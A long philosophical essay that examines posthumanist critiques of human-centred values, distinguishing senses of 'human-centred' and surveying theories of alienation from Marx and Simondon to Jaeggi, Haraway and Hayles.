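# Posthumanist critiques of human-centred values and the claim that humanity is alienated

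## Humanism, posthumanism and the senses of "human-centred"

Posthumanism is a movement in philosophy and the humanities whose members question the central place that Western thought gives to human beings. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter, in *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, describes it as playing with the idea of a worldview that no longer has humanity at its centre. Academics have used the word regularly since the early 1990s but disagree about what it commits them to. Some criticise an idea of the human without seeking to change actual humans. Others hope to rebuild the human body with technology, and a few would be content to see artificial minds replace humanity.

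Posthumanists often argue that people's high opinion of humanity stops them from accepting other forms of intelligence. Several also say that humanity is alienated, meaning it has a deficient or broken relation to something it is, makes or depends on. Defenders of human-centred values answer that a person can favour human beings, and live by human values, without holding false beliefs about other minds. Whether the two sides really disagree depends a good deal on what "human-centred" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

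### What humanists hold

Humanism is the family of views that human beings have a distinctive worth. Humanists usually base that worth on reason, freedom or the idea that humans are made in the image of God.

Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, a philosopher of the Italian Renaissance, gave the version based on freedom its best-known form. In his *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, God tells the first man that he stands at the centre of the world, where he can most easily look round at everything in it. Unlike every other creature, he has no fixed nature and must act as "the free and proud shaper" of his own being, able to sink to the level of the brutes or rise to the divine. Pico thus distinguishes humans by their lack of settled traits, which makes his humanism hard to define. Herbrechter suspects that humanists had an interest in leaving the human undefined.

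By the eighteenth century the emphasis had moved from humanity's place in creation to what people could do for one another. In *Encyclopedia*, an article for the reference work he edited, Diderot explains that the editors gather the knowledge scattered over the earth and pass it on so that later generations, being better educated, may also become more virtuous and happier. He treats humanity as both the author of the project and its judge, and hopes that he and his contemporaries will not die "without having deserved well of the human race".

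Definitions of humanism differ in how much they require a humanist to believe. Herbrechter, in *Critical Posthumanism*, attributes three beliefs to the tradition: that humans share a universal nature, that they differ radically from animals and from machines, and that they are free subjects who direct their own history from a position above the rest of nature. This is a critic's summary, and many humanists would not accept all of it. The philosopher Jack Wearing (2024), in *Thinking Against Humanism?*, adapts a much thinner definition from Cora Diamond, on which a humanist holds only that the notion "human being" can properly supply a reason for treating a creature in one way rather than another. A humanist in this sense can hold any view about whether octopuses think or whether a machine could. A posthumanist could therefore refute all three of the beliefs Herbrechter lists without refuting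 this thinner humanism.

### The antihumanist break

Antihumanism is the view that "the human" is a product of history, language or social structure and cannot serve as a foundation for philosophy. Posthumanists draw in particular on two twentieth-century texts, one by Michel Foucault and one by Martin Heidegger. Only Foucault's argument fits this definition closely. Heidegger attacks humanism on very different grounds.

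In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre presented existentialism as a humanism, using a formula borrowed from Heidegger's *Being and Time*. In November 1946, the French philosopher Jean Beaufret wrote to Heidegger to ask what role humanism still had in his thinking. The Heidegger scholar Andrew J. Mitchell notes that the reply was Heidegger's first publication after the war. It came while a French denazification committee barred him from teaching.

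In *Letter on "Humanism"*, Heidegger (1946) objects to the old definition of man as the rational animal. This definition begins with what humans share with the beasts and then adds something extra. Heidegger thinks that such definitions miss the human essence, whether the addition is an immortal soul, the power of reason or the character of a person, because they all start from the animal. He calls this essence "ek-sistence", a standing in "the clearing of being". Very roughly, things show up for human beings as things that are, and people can only reason about what has already shown up. Reason depends on this openness, so it cannot be what defines us. This is why he complains that humanism does not set the worth of the human being "high enough".

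Posthumanists cannot easily claim Heidegger as a predecessor, because he rejects the humanist definition of the human but still separates humans from everything else, if anything more sharply than humanists did. He writes that, as far as experience shows, only humans ek-sist, and he holds that even the human body is essentially different from an animal organism.

Heidegger also assures his readers that he is not defending the inhuman, but Wearing finds this assurance weaker than it sounds. By "inhuman" Heidegger means a human being who has fallen outside the human essence, out of the right relation to being, which is not what most people mean when they call a massacre inhuman. He treats evil more as an event in the history of being than as something people do, which removes responsibility from the people who commit it. This matters given his association with National Socialism in the early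 1930s and his near silence afterwards about the Holocaust. Wearing concludes that Heidegger has disowned concepts that people need in order to resist cruelty. Wearing is rightly more tentative about antihumanism in general, since antihumanists may share little beyond what they reject. But he thinks they need to show that their position does not harm real human beings or our concern for them.

In *The Order of Things*, Foucault (1966) compares how Europeans studied living beings, language and wealth from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. Around 1800, all three fields changed within a few years. Scholars replaced general grammar with a historical study of languages, reclassified nature by comparative anatomy, and built a political economy around labour and production. Foucault argues that "man", in his special sense, arrived with this change, as a being who both studies the world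 and is studied by empirical sciences of life, work and speech. He sees this figure as an effect of the new arrangement of knowledge, not something scholars had finally noticed, so another arrangement could remove it. He wagers that if the present one crumbled, man would vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea".

Foucault's sentence is conditional and does not predict that the human species will die out, though the image has misled people. He also says in the foreword to the English edition that he set aside the question of what caused the changes he describes.

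Pico looks like a counterexample, since he put man at the centre of the world three centuries before 1800. Foucault could reply that Pico's Adam has a place in an order that God made, and that nobody was yet studying man as the object of a human science. That seems a fair reply, but it narrows the claim to one conception of man in European scholarship. People may have believed that humans are special for as long as there have been people. A late date also does not make an idea false. Chemists arrived at the concept of oxygen in the eighteenth century, but oxygen existed before then. Foucault's history does undermine the thought that the modern picture of man is obvious and needs no defence. The French philosopher Étienne Balibar reports that discussions of posthumanism in anthropology have revived interest in Foucault's claim, though he thinks the main interest today lies in the analyses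 behind it.

### Posthumanism, transhumanism and inhumanism

Critical posthumanism is the continuing critique of humanism, aimed at its exclusivity and hubris. It has no programme for replacing humans, and Herbrechter wrote in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) that it "does not focus on the supersession of the human". He also calls humanism's cultural, moral and scientific achievements undeniable. Transhumanism is the programme of enhancing human beings by technology. Herbrechter opposes it and calls it a "hyperhumanism" because transhumanists carry on the old hope of perfecting humanity, as in Pico's account of Adam shaping himself. Rational inhumanism is the philosopher Reza Negarestani's view that to be human is to be committed to reason, which may revise every given human trait.

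The word "posthuman" causes much confusion. Transhumanists use it for a future being they hope to become. Herbrechter uses it for a figure that helps people argue about what being human means, even if no such being ever exists.

### Four things "human-centred" can mean

A *human-centred standard* is a test of mind or intelligence modelled on how humans think and perform. Someone applies such a standard when they judge whether an animal is intelligent by whether it does what a clever person would do.

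*Human-centred priority* means giving human interests more weight than the comparable interests of other beings. It is a view about what matters, not about who can think. Herbrechter is objecting to this priority when he complains that humanism has in effect always meant "humans first".

*Human-sourced values* are values held by humans, whichever beings those values favour. A woman who gives her savings to protect a coral reef is acting on a human-sourced value, as is a posthumanist who calls for justice between species. A value can therefore come from humans without favouring them, and critics who infer that it favours humans from its source alone have left out a step in their argument.

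All three differ from the *human-centred self-image*, the belief that humans rank highest or stand apart because of some capacity only they have. This belief is, or at least rests on, a claim about the world, so evidence can count against it.

Suppose an aquarium keeper has watched an octopus learn to open jars and slip out of its tank. She thinks it is intelligent, and her judgement doesn't depend on its resembling a person, which it hardly does. She also no longer believes that intelligence puts humans in a class of their own. When the building floods, she can save either the octopus or a visitor's child, and she saves the child without hesitating. She has given up the human-centred standard and the human-centred self-image, at least where it rested on intelligence, but she has kept human-centred priority. Her choice may be right or wrong, but she didn't make it because she overlooked some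 fact about octopus cognition. Even if she had saved the octopus, the values she acted on would still have come from a human being.

A person can also hold the self-image without the priority. They might believe that only humans can reason morally and conclude that they must weigh an animal's pain exactly as they weigh their own. Herbrechter denies that humans are exceptional in their being, yet he gives them a special responsibility for the planet's other inhabitants.

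### The obstruction claim

With these distinctions in place it is possible to set out the argument about other minds. The *obstruction claim*, as a label for it, is the claim that a human-centred self-image keeps people from accepting non-human intelligence. Laid out in steps:

1. Many people believe that humans rank highest or stand apart because of some capacity only they have, and they commonly take that capacity to be intelligence or reason.
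2. Someone who believes this has a motive to discount signs of the same capacity in anything else.
3. People act on the motive. They test other beings against a human-centred standard, or they raise the bar when something clears it.
4. Some non-human beings are intelligent, and without this discounting people would accept that they are.

Conclusion: the human-centred self-image keeps people from accepting intelligence that is really there.

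In this argument, the self-image causes the damage, partly through human-centred standards. But such standards can also do damage by themselves. A psychologist may use tests designed for humans only because she has no others, and fail to notice a mind that works differently. To fix this, she needs better tests rather than a humbler view of humanity. So evidence that people misjudge other minds by human standards supports the obstruction claim only if there is also evidence that the self-image causes the misjudgement.

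Neither human-centred priority nor human-sourced values appear in the argument. A posthumanist could bring in human-centred priority only by adding a premise, for instance that people deny minds to the creatures they want to use. It is hard to see how human-sourced values could come in at all, since a person who fully accepts an octopus's intelligence still values things as a human.

Critical posthumanists can draw support for the second step from Freud's idea of wounds to human narcissism. Herbrechter's list of these wounds includes Darwin, who made man one primate among many; Marx, who denied that individuals freely make their own history; Nietzsche, who made truth relative; and Freud, who denied that the conscious ego controls its own thoughts. If discoveries can hurt people's pride in being human, people plausibly resist some of them. But most educated people came to accept Darwin, so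 the list better fits the claim that the self-image delays acceptance than the claim that it prevents it.

Not all posthumanists want to apply the argument to machines. Herbrechter questions whether only humans have minds and consciousness, but mainly on behalf of animals, and he doubts that machines will soon become conscious.

### Three steps of acceptance

"Accepting non-human intelligence" can mean accepting that a being is intelligent, that it has moral status, or that it is entitled to power. The first is a claim about what the being can do. The second means that its interests count for its own sake, which requires that it have interests. The third means that it may rightly make decisions that bind others, which raises questions about consent and about who can remove it if it decides badly.

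None of these steps implies the next. A newborn baby has moral status, though it can solve fewer problems than a crow. A ten-year-old may be cleverer than many voters, and everyone agrees that her interests count, but no country lets her vote in national elections. People can also give power to something without assuming it has interests, as when they let an automatic system close a railway crossing.

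Herbrechter conflates capacity with power when he writes about artificial intelligence. He says that each time people accept that AI has matched or surpassed humans at something, they give up a piece of themselves and become more dependent. Handing over the work might well do that, but a person can admit that a machine does the work well and still keep doing it herself. An amateur chess player, for example, can know that a program would beat her and go on choosing her own moves. The opposite mistake is to infer a system's right to rule from its intelligence alone. Someone who refuses to put a highly capable system in charge of a city may still recognise its intelligence.

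## What humanity is said to be alienated from

Anyone who makes a claim of alienation has to say who is alienated, from what, and by what standard the relation is deficient. A person may be alienated from a brother she grew up with and no longer speaks to, but nobody would say she is alienated from most of the people on earth, with whom she has no relation at all. She is distant from both, but only her relation with her brother has gone wrong, and judging that it has requires some idea of how siblings ought to get on.

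The claim that humanity is alienated leaves out what humanity is alienated from. It is also imprecise about who is alienated, since humanity includes both factory owners and their workers. Philosophers have given conflicting answers. Karl Marx thought that workers had lost control of their own activity and should take it back. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon thought that people had lost touch with machines. Others, including the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner and the feminist collective Laboria Cuboniks, think that some distance from oneself or from nature makes people free, in which case there is nothing to restore.

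### From Feuerbach's God to Marx's factory

In *The Essence of Christianity* (1841), the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach argued that believers worship human powers without knowing it. An individual's knowledge, love and life are limited, but people can imagine knowledge and love without those limits because the human species has them to a degree that no individual does. Believers attribute these perfections to a separate being and then feel worthless beside it. "To enrich God, man must become poor," Feuerbach wrote. He judges believers to be alienated from their own powers by the standard of a human essence, which he identifies with reason, will and love. Feuerbach's remedy is for people to recognise these powers as human. He thinks people value humanity too little, whereas posthumanists usually complain that people value it too much.

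Marx kept this pattern in his *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844* but applied it to labour instead of religion. Here a change of belief would not be enough, because workers really do produce something that has power over them. Fritz (2021), in *Alienation Beyond the Human*, separates the "economic fact" of alienated labour from the wider alienation that Marx thinks follows from it. Marx describes four kinds of alienation: from the product, from the activity of working, from species-being (what is distinctive of human life) and from other people.

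A woman who sews collars in a shirt factory for an hourly wage, for example, is alienated from her product because the shirts belong to the firm, which spends the profit on faster machines and then raises her target, so her own product makes her day harder. She is alienated from her activity because the production line sets her pace and someone else designs the collars, and she feels that her own life starts when the shift ends.

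The machinist is also alienated from her species-being. Marx thought that animals produce to meet immediate needs, whereas people can also produce when they need nothing, and create "according to the laws of beauty". She can picture a shirt, decide how it should hang and change her mind halfway through, but her work, where she might have used this ability, is only her way of paying the rent. Finally, she is alienated from other people, because she competes for shifts with the woman at the next machine and knows the owner only as the person who has what she made.

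On Sunday, she sews a dress for her daughter at home. Her hands move much as they do at the factory, and she may be just as tired afterwards, but Marx would not call this alienated labour. His complaint is about her situation at the factory, not about sewing, machines or her mood. Even if she likes the factory and has good friends there, he would still say that she is alienated.

This lets him say that contented people can be badly off, but it also makes his argument depend heavily on his standard. Someone who thinks that prayer or friendship is the best part of human life has no reason to measure the machinist's life by how freely she produces. Fritz reports that critics have attacked Marx relentlessly for treating labour as the human essence. Marx soon changed his account. In his *Theses on Feuerbach*, written in 1845, he called the human essence "the ensemble of the social relations" and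 denied that it was something inside each individual. The French Marxist Louis Althusser later argued that Marx broke with humanism at about this time.

### The Marxist charge against "Man"

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Friedrich Engels mock German socialists who took French criticisms of money and wrote "alienation of humanity" underneath. Marx and Engels say these writers had stopped speaking for workers and spoke instead for "Man in general, who belongs to no class, has no reality".

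Marxists can say much the same of posthumanists. If a posthumanist writes that humanity has made itself the master of nature and cut itself off from other living things, a Marxist can reply that a machinist hasn't mastered anything. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg made a similar argument about climate change in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014). They point out that the owners of British industry chose steam power, and that blaming the human species for the results hides who made that choice and who profited. On this view, posthumanists mistake a relation between classes for a fact about humanity, and then recommend humility to people who never had much power.

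The charge is fair against anyone who writes about human arrogance without asking whose arrogance it is. It also applies to the young Marx, since species-being is a claim about Man in general. It has less force against critical posthumanists who say that "Man" never covered everybody. It doesn't refute the obstruction claim about other minds, because the machinist may have no power over animals and still be sure that they cannot think.

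In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Guest (2025) applies Marx's later idea of fetishism to artificial intelligence. Marx said that in a market a social relation between people takes on "the fantastic form of a relation between things". Guest thinks something similar happens when people believe that a machine thinks for itself.

Guest defines AI as any relation in which an artefact seems to take over some human cognitive labour, however small. The definition is deliberately wide and includes the alarm clock, which replaced people like Mary Smith, who woke the dockers of Limehouse with a peashooter. She is concerned with what each relation does to human skill and how far it hides human work. An abacus gives its user a new skill. A calculator does little harm to an adult who can already add, but a child who uses one too early may never learn to. A garment factory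 displaces the tailor and hides the people who sew the clothes.

Guest groups chatbots and image generators with the factory and judges them harmful in every case she considers. She compares them to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that toured from the late eighteenth century with a person hidden in its cabinet. With a chatbot, the hidden people are programmers, badly paid data workers and everyone whose writing went into the training data. Guest therefore considers AI human-centred, because it always depends on human cognition. But "human-centred" here describes where AI comes from. Like a human-sourced value, something people make may or may not favour people, and Guest thinks chatbots are bad for them.

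Her argument goes against the obstruction claim, since she thinks people see too much mind in machines because they cannot see the workers. The hidden labour is real, and her account explains why people overlook it, but it is much less clear that this labour is all they overlook.

One of Guest's own examples suggests otherwise. Katherine Johnson calculated spacecraft trajectories for NASA, and when her colleagues began to use electronic computers, they asked her to check a trajectory a machine had calculated. She found it was correct. Guest complains, with reason, that history long left out women like Johnson, but we can give Johnson credit and still accept that the machine got the answer right. Similarly, we can't learn how a chatbot produces a new answer just from knowing that workers rated its earlier ones.

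Guest also rejects benchmark scores as evidence about machine cognition, because a machine can match human behaviour without doing what humans do to produce it. That is a good reason not to infer a human-like mind from a human-like score, but it leaves open whether a machine could be intelligent in some other way, a possibility that interests many posthumanists.

### Simondon on machines and strangers

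If the workers bought the shirt factory and ran it together, that would answer much of Marx's complaint, but Simondon thought the machinist could still be nearly as alienated as before.

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), Simondon accepts that workers become alienated when they no longer own their means of production, but he denies that this is the only cause. Barthélémy (2012), in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, explains that Simondon saw a more basic alienation, which was "physical and mental". An artisan holds the tools, guides them and judges the work as it goes along. The industrial machine took over the role of tool-bearer and left the worker to feed it and clear up after it. Workers would still be doing this if they owned the machine. The owner was no closer to the machine, since he knew it mainly as an investment.

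Barthélémy adds that the sociologist Georges Friedmann made the same argument at about the same time and found this alienation in communist countries too, which is some evidence that public ownership isn't enough to end it. But workers in state factories did not control them either, so a Marxist can reply that ownership never truly changed hands. Simondon's diagnosis is less original than his remedy. Marx had already written in *Capital* that the craftsman uses a tool, whereas in the factory the machine uses the worker.

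Simondon blames culture, meaning the ideas and values through which people understand their world. He writes that culture treats technical objects as people treat a stranger when carried away by primitive xenophobia, in a passage reproduced in *Dossier Simondon* (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023). People sometimes treat machines as mere useful matter and at other times talk of robots with hostile intentions, though no educated person would credit a figure in a painting with a will of its own. In *Culture and technics*, Simondon (1965) connects this with the habit of regarding culture as a store of disinterested values and technics as a mere arrangement of means.

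Simondon builds an argument on the comparison with strangers. In the book's 2017 English translation, he describes a stereotype as a flat image that people form when they know foreigners only in relation to themselves. Meeting several foreigners one after another doesn't help much, and leads either to xenophobia or to an equally passionate xenophilia. People get past the stereotype when they see foreigners dealing with one another. In the same way, he thinks, people need to see how machines relate to one another and to their own parts.

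His remedy is therefore a *technical culture*, in which people would learn how machines work and how they came to be, and would consider this part of being educated. The machinist would maintain, adjust and improve machines instead of serving them.

This depends on what Simondon calls the *margin of indetermination*. A sewing machine that can make only one seam, at one speed, in one kind of cloth hardly needs an operator, but it is useless when the cloth changes. A better machine leaves some of its behaviour open, so that the thickness of the cloth or a decision by the operator can alter what it does. This room for variation is its margin of indetermination, and Simondon calls a machine that has it an open machine.

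Simondon also argues that a perfect automaton is impossible. Information can affect a machine only if the machine could do more than one thing next. A perfect automaton could do only one thing next, yet it would still have to receive information and act on it, which is a contradiction. Open machines need people to interpret them and coordinate them with one another, a role he compares to an orchestra conductor's.

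*Introduction to Simondon*, which the journal *Radical Philosophy* published alongside the 1965 essay, objects that Simondon takes for granted that someone has the power to carry out his educational programme, and that he trusts political institutions to be neutral. The machinist could understand every part of the production line and still have no right to slow it down. Simondon can answer part of this because, as Fritz points out, he thought collective ownership could reduce alienation if it allowed workers to come to understand their machines. It therefore seems best to read him as adding a condition to Marx's, so that the machinist needs both the right to change the line and the knowledge to do it.

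### What the stranger turns out to be

Simondon compares the rejection of machines to xenophobia, and he says that philosophers have a duty towards technical objects like the one they once had in the abolition of slavery. In his comparison, the xenophobe fails to see that the stranger is human. The machine is a stranger with something human shut up inside it, because its working parts preserve the gestures and thinking of the people who invented it. The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that people are prejudiced against artificial minds. A culture that welcomed machines would be recognising more of what humans have done, which falls well short of accepting a non-human mind.

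The rest of what Simondon says fits this reading. He denies that robots exist, and says that a robot is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. De Vries, Feenberg and De Boever quote him in *Book Symposium on The Philosophy of Simondon* calling the machine "a being that finds in man its unity, its finality". Barthélémy is right that he was no antihumanist. Simondon thought that each age has to discover its own humanism by asking what most threatens to alienate people. In the sixteenth century the threat was intellectual stereotypes, in the eighteenth it was a rigid social hierarchy, and in the twentieth it was dependence on distant powers that people did not understand. He uses human freedom as the standard for judging whether people are alienated.

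Simondon does give machines some independence. His favourite example is the Guimbal turbine, whose generator sits inside the water pipe that drives it. The flowing water cools the generator, which can therefore be small enough to fit in the pipe, where the water can cool it. Fritz takes this to show that an object has requirements its inventor has to discover, so inventors do not simply impose a plan on passive matter. But a turbine can have requirements of this sort without being intelligent, having interests or being entitled to make decisions.

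A posthumanist can still borrow Simondon's account of how stereotypes work, but has to argue separately that there is a mind behind the stereotype. If pride in being human distorts people's judgement, as in the obstruction claim, they should underrate machines. If the cause is ignorance of how machines work, as Simondon argues, some people should underrate them and others should idolise them. Psychologists can test such attitudes by experiment, but Simondon did not.

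### Alienation as a condition of freedom

Plessner thought that people had never been at one with themselves. In *Levels of Organic Life and the Human* (1928), he compares how plants, animals and humans relate to their bodies and surroundings. An animal lives from a centre, in that it feels and acts from its body, here and now, but it cannot observe itself doing so. Humans live from a centre too, but they can also take up a position outside it. Plessner calls this *eccentric positionality*. A dog with toothache is in pain, but a woman with toothache also knows that she has a body with a bad tooth in it, and may wonder how she looks to other people.

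Because humans stand outside themselves in this way, they have no ready-made way of life and must make one with tools, clothes and customs. Plessner therefore says that humans are artificial by nature. He later defended social roles against the complaint that they alienate people from their true selves. On his view, the machinist does not betray herself when she is polite to a supervisor she dislikes, because the role lets her keep part of herself private.

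For Plessner, every human being lives at a distance from his or her own bodily centre, but he has no standard by which this counts as a failure. If alienation means a deficient relation, this distance is not alienation, though other people mistake it for that. Plessner warns them not to try to cure it.

Plessner defines being human by a structure, not a body, and he allows that a creature of quite a different shape could have that structure. His view therefore leaves room for non-human minds, at least those that can stand back from themselves as people do, even though it might look like only a new way to set humans above animals.

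Laboria Cuboniks, a collective of six, goes further and asks for more alienation. In its 2015 manifesto, *Xenofeminism: A Politics for Alienation*, the collective writes that the construction of freedom "involves not less but more alienation". It objects to the use of nature to justify injustice. Queer and trans people have been told that they are unnatural, and women that nature meant them to look after children. If a manager tells the machinist that sewing suits her because women have nimble fingers and patient temperaments, she has no need to feel closer to her nature.

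The collective thinks that nature, meaning whatever science can study, is all there is, so it is not claiming that people can escape nature in this sense. Its members also think that people may alter any part of nature, and that nobody can infer how things ought to be from how they are by nature. They call xenofeminism "a rationalism" and insist that reason belongs to neither sex. Rational inhumanism shares this trust in reason.

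In *Appropriating the Alien*, Goh (2019) objects that the manifesto uses "alienation" in at least four ways. The word can mean a general modern malaise or the exclusion of women from a patriarchal society. It also suggests the aliens of science fiction, and sometimes Marx's alienated labour. The collective never says clearly which of these it wants more of.

Goh also objects to the claim that "we are all alienated". At the launch, members of the collective said that they were all white and from the Global North. For people whom colonial rulers had treated as less than human, being alien was not an opportunity to seize. She quotes the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, who said of the Negritude movement, "Our struggle was a struggle against alienation." She also argues that a general call for alienation does not account for the very unequal conditions under which people work.

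Goh goes too far when she suggests that the manifesto's kind of politics takes pleasure in alienated labour. The collective says it wants to eliminate the "abominable conditions" under which factory workers labour. But she is right about the ambiguity, and it matters. The machinist would gain by distancing herself from the manager's idea of women, but the firm's control over her day harms her. She could have more of that distance without more of that control, but a slogan that asks for "more alienation" could mean either. If the collective said only that nobody should take nature as a guide to how to live, it would keep its argument but lose its connection to Marx.

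### The dilemma about essence

The xenofeminists don't need a human essence, because they don't think anyone has lost anything by leaving nature behind. Posthumanists who use alienation as a complaint have more trouble doing without one. If they say humans have an essence, they can explain what people have lost, but they accept an idea that Foucault and many posthumanists set out to attack. If they deny it, humans are whatever history and technology have made them, and it is unclear why a new way of living should count as a loss. For example, if people have no essence, someone who spends her evenings on a phone can't be further from it than someone who spends them weaving.

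Posthumanists can judge a relation to nature without a theory of human nature by appealing to what people depend on. A town that poisons the river it drinks from has a bad relation to the river because the townspeople have an interest in staying alive. But this standard only rules out harmful relations. If the town measured the river carefully and took exactly as much water as it could without running short, it would meet the standard. Many posthumanists would still call the town alienated, and they would need another standard to justify that.

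In *Alienation* (2005; English translation 2014), the German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi gives an account of alienation that does not require a true self. She calls alienation a "relation of relationlessness", meaning that an alienated person still has a relation to her life or her work but cannot make it her own. Jaeggi calls making something one's own *appropriation*, and thinks that people change both themselves and the thing as they do it.

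One of Jaeggi's examples is a young academic who takes a job, marries and moves to the suburbs. Each step is sensible and unforced, but after a while his life seems to be running by itself. He is alienated because he no longer sees his life as something he decided on and could still change, not because he has betrayed his nature or because suburbs are bad. His neighbour may live in exactly the same way without being alienated. Jaeggi's standard concerns how people lead their lives and leaves open what they should choose.

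This test works fairly well for the machinist. We can ask whether she can question how the factory does things, and whether anything happens when she does. A contented worker might still count as alienated under this test, as Marx wanted, without anyone having to claim that free production is the human essence.

A posthumanist may suspect that Jaeggi has reintroduced a human essence under another name. Her standard favours people who direct their own lives, and Herbrechter listed the belief that humans are free subjects among those he attributed to humanism. A monk who has vowed obedience seems to be a problem for her, though she could say that he makes the vow his own each time he reaffirms it. People who have never asked whether they could live differently are a harder case for her.

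Jaeggi's best answer is that her standard comes from modern societies, whose members already expect to have a say in how they live. If so, it rests on history and needs no fixed human nature. A posthumanist can accept this more easily than a human essence, but should admit that the standard comes largely from humanists. It also applies only to beings that can lead a life and ask whether it is their own, which excludes machines and probably most animals.

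### Whether a machine can be alienated

Fritz tries to include them by building on Simondon, who wrote that technical objects are themselves alienated. The argument starts from Simondon's claim that an individual is never quite finished. A living thing forms as a partial solution to tensions between itself and its surroundings, and some potential for further change remains. In Fritz's example, hunting and purring make an animal a cat, rather than following from a cat's essence.

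Fritz uses "alienation from time" for the mistake of treating something as finished and defining it by a single purpose. People who do this read its past as leading up to that purpose and allow it no other future. The owner of the shirt factory alienates the sewing machine if he sees it only as a thing for making collars. Fritz's other example is a penguin in a Chicago zoo, whose keepers have to rebuild its surroundings. Because the enclosure then stays the same, the penguin cannot develop new ways of dealing with it.

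This account supplies every part of an alienation claim without mentioning a human essence. The alienated being can be anything that might still develop. It is alienated from its own possible futures, and the standard is that those futures should stay open. But it is hard to see why they should. Fritz denies that becoming is good in itself but says that blocking it is generally unhealthy or dangerous, citing Simondon's account of anxiety.

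Anxiety may be good evidence of alienation in people, and perhaps in other animals. Barthélémy notes that Simondon rooted anxiety in the feelings of living animals. As far as anyone knows, a sewing machine feels nothing when its owner never adjusts it. Simondon also warned against treating machines as living things, and held that the two were only analogous.

An open future is not always desirable, even for beings that can suffer. A virus also has possible futures, and people are right to prevent some of them. To say which developments deserve protection, Fritz would need to say whose interests they serve. Fritz's claim that becoming is a sort of law of all being doesn't help with this, and it seems to extend the idea of an essence from humans to everything.

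Fritz could defend a more modest claim, that people who treat a machine as finished may never find out what else they could do with it. A machinist who understood her machine might discover a better way to sew a collar, or a use for the machine that its makers had not thought of. If the factory never gives her the chance, the loss is hers rather than the machine's.

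## Critical posthumanism: the human ideal as a tool of exclusion

Critical posthumanists have a complaint against humanism that doesn't require anyone to be alienated. They say that "the human" was never a neutral name for a species. European thinkers modelled it on one sort of person and then used it to rank everybody else. Put together from several writers, the argument goes like this:

1. Humanists defined "Man" by a favoured type, a reasoning and self-governing person who was usually also male, European and propertied.
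2. They ranked other people lower the further those people seemed to fall short of the type.
3. People use the same ranking, with reason at the top, to decide how they may treat animals and machines.
4. Letting more beings into the favoured group leaves the ranking in place, because the newcomers get in by resembling the members it already has.

Conclusion: people should give up the ideal, not merely widen it.

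### The favoured type

The philosopher Rosi Braidotti, one of the best-known critical posthumanists, argues in *The Posthuman* (2013) that the "Man" of humanism was presented as standing for everyone but was in practice white, male, able-bodied and a full citizen of a recognised state. Her emblem for this ideal is Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, a well-proportioned male body inside a circle and a square.

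Philosophers ranked people in this way long before the Renaissance. In the *Politics*, Aristotle holds that the soul naturally rules the body, that tame animals are better off under human rule, and that men naturally rule women. He defends slavery on the same principle. The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood argued in *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993) that such rankings support one another. If people think women are closer to nature than men are, then believing that nature is inferior gives them a reason to rule over women.

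Much historical evidence supports the second step. In 1789 the French National Assembly declared the rights of man and of the citizen, but women could not vote. Two years later Olympe de Gouges responded with a declaration of the rights of woman. But her response also counts against the conclusion, because she used the humanists' own words to show that they had left her out. Anyone who wants to give up the ideal has to explain why excluded people so often found it useful.

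It is also hard to know how much harm the ideal did by itself. A planter who made his money from slavery had a reason to continue it regardless of what he had read, and he may have adopted a theory that some people are inferior only afterwards. Not every humanist measured people by how well they reason, either. Christian humanists, including popes, have based human worth on something that a newborn baby and a philosopher have equally. This doesn't show that the ideal was harmless, since a convenient excuse can help keep a cruel practice going, but people might also continue the practice after giving up the excuse.

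### Broken boundaries and missing bodies

A ranking of humans over animals and machines is easiest to defend if clear boundaries separate them. *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016), first published in 1985, argues that three boundaries had broken down by the late twentieth century. Language, tool use, social behaviour and mental events no longer convincingly separated humans from animals. The boundary between organisms and machines was also breaking down. Earlier machines could not move or design themselves, but now, Haraway wrote, "our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert". Microelectronics had blurred the boundary between the physical and the non-physical, because the new devices were tiny and almost invisible, and worked by signals.

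Haraway uses the figure of the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism. The cyborg has no lost wholeness to recover, and she says it has no interest in "unalienated labor", so she doesn't have to say what humans have become alienated from. She accepts that the cyborg isn't innocent, because it came out of militarism and capitalism, and she cites the $84 billion for command, control, communications and intelligence in the 1984 US defence budget. She hopes it can still turn against these origins, as illegitimate children are often unfaithful to their fathers.

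Haraway argues for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and for responsibility in their construction". People can still draw boundaries, but they have to take responsibility for them. For example, doctors who define death by the loss of brain function have drawn a boundary, and on her view they should defend it by what it does for patients and families, without claiming that they simply found it in nature.

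Even if humans differ from other animals only by degree, someone can still rank them by degree. Haraway's argument therefore counts against the human-centred claim that humans stand apart, but not against the claim that they rank highest. Blurring boundaries also does not reliably help people at the bottom. Herbrechter thinks that the cyborg's subversive phase was short, because businesses readily sold new hybrids and lifestyles while the gap between rich and poor grew.

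One way of joining humans to machines still ranks mind above body. *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999) traces how people came to think of information as separate from the material that carries it. It opens with the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. You sit alone with two computer terminals and use the replies to work out which of two hidden respondents is the man and which the woman or, in another version, which is the human and which the machine. For Hayles, the set-up matters whatever the verdict, because hiding the bodies makes intelligence look like mere skill with symbols.

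In 1948 Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable it was among all the messages the sender could have chosen. His definition ignores what the message means and what carries it. Engineers had a good reason to leave these out, because the same definition then works equally well for a telegram and a telephone call. The problem arose when people concluded that a mind was a pattern of this sort and could leave its body behind. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a surgeon copying a brain into a computer bit by bit. Hayles argues that none of this was inevitable. Shannon's contemporary Donald MacKay had proposed a theory that included a message's effect on the person who received it, but that effect was much harder to measure.

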